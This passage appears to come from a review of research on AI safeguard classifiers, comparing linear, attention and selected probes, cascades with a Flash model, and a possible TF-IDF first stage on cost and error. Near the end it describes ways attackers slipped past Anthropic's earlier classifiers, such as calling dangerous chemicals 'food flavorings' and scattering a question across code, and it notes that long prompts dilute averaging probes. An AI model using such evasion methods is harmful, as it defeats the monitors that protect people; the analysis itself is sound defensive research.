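Probes can lose accuracy on any unfamiliar kind of text, as Fomin's held-out datasets showed. Here, the linear probe lost accuracy because it averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt. In a 900,000-token prompt that is mostly program code, a 100-token harmful request makes up only 1/9,000 of the tokens averaged. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it still missed most of these attacks.

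The selected probe calculates a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so surrounding text cannot dilute a harmful request. But a long prompt gives the probe many more chances to raise a false alarm. It flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the linear probe.

A simpler way to catch attacks in long prompts raised far more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues smoothed the linear probe's token scores with a moving average and used the highest smoothed value. This cut missed attacks in long prompts to 1.7%, but the probe then flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked well, with a weighted error of 2.38%, but made training 22 times as expensive.

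Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade. Anthropic's escalates anything the probe flags, whereas this one uses the probe's verdict when its score is very high or very low and sends the cases in between to Flash. It had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the error bars overlap, so the improvement in accuracy may be due to chance.

The saving at the cascade's most accurate setting is also unclear, because the paper says in one place that 8% of prompts go to Flash and in another that about 3% do. If those prompts are of typical length, the saving is between 12-fold and 33-fold.

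### How much tuning each method received

Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data. Compared with a typical run, choosing the best one reduced test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, though the median reduction was only 0.3. The linear probe's error fell only from 6.4% to 6.2%. Every kind of probe in the main comparison had the same number of tries, so the amount of tuning does not explain why the selected probe beat the linear one.

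Kramár and colleagues tested fewer variants of the prompted language models than of the probes. They tried nine sets of instructions, and none improved on the original in both false alarms and missed attacks. For the probes, they also used an automated system, AlphaEvolve, to generate and test about 2,500 designs. The best had an error of 2.53%, not significantly different from the selected probe's 2.64%, so the much larger search improved little on a good design made by hand.

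Other settings did favour the larger probes. In a separate test on public datasets with the open model Gemma 2, the attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.814 for Kramár and colleagues' linear probe. But a logistic regression from earlier research, also linear, had reached 0.944 on the same datasets. Against this stronger baseline, the attention probe's lead falls from 0.16 to 0.03.

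Kramár and colleagues noticed this and used the earlier result as their reference for linear methods. They attribute the low score to training settings chosen for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. The linear probe in the cyberattack tests may also have been trained with settings chosen for larger probes, in which case better settings would have lowered its 6.18% error. They probably would not have helped much with long prompts, because the averaging would still have diluted the attacks.

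### A word-count filter as the first stage

None of the main comparisons in these three papers includes a keyword filter or a word-count classifier. The papers show that a well-designed probe can do much of the work of a language model, but they leave open whether a method that needs even less compute could replace the probe.

Under the cost formula, a TF-IDF filter, which takes almost no compute to run, could escalate up to 43% of traffic without using more compute than Anthropic's first cascade. To match the compute of the system with the probe, it could escalate only 5.5%. As in Kale and Vishwanath's estimates for tool outputs, the total depends more on the number of second checks than on the first check.

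A word-count filter might do well if the first stage only has to recognise a subject. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a fast first-stage classifier to decide whether text is about biology. Biology has a distinctive vocabulary, so a tuned TF-IDF classifier would be an obvious baseline.

It would probably do worse against determined attackers. Some attackers of Anthropic's earlier classifiers had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", and others scattered the words of a question across a computer program. A probe may do better against these tricks, because the chat model has to decode the real meaning to give a useful answer.

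Outside researchers cannot settle this because Anthropic's attack data and Google's cyberattack prompts are private. Lin could re-run BM25 on Robust04 because the documents and relevance judgements were available to other researchers. Academic benchmarks also lack the companies' month of live traffic, their data on the compute each check uses, and their attacks by people competing for rewards of up to $35,000. The companies could train a TF-IDF classifier on the examples they already use for their probes and report what share of attacks it escalates when it sends 5.5% of live traffic to the second stage.
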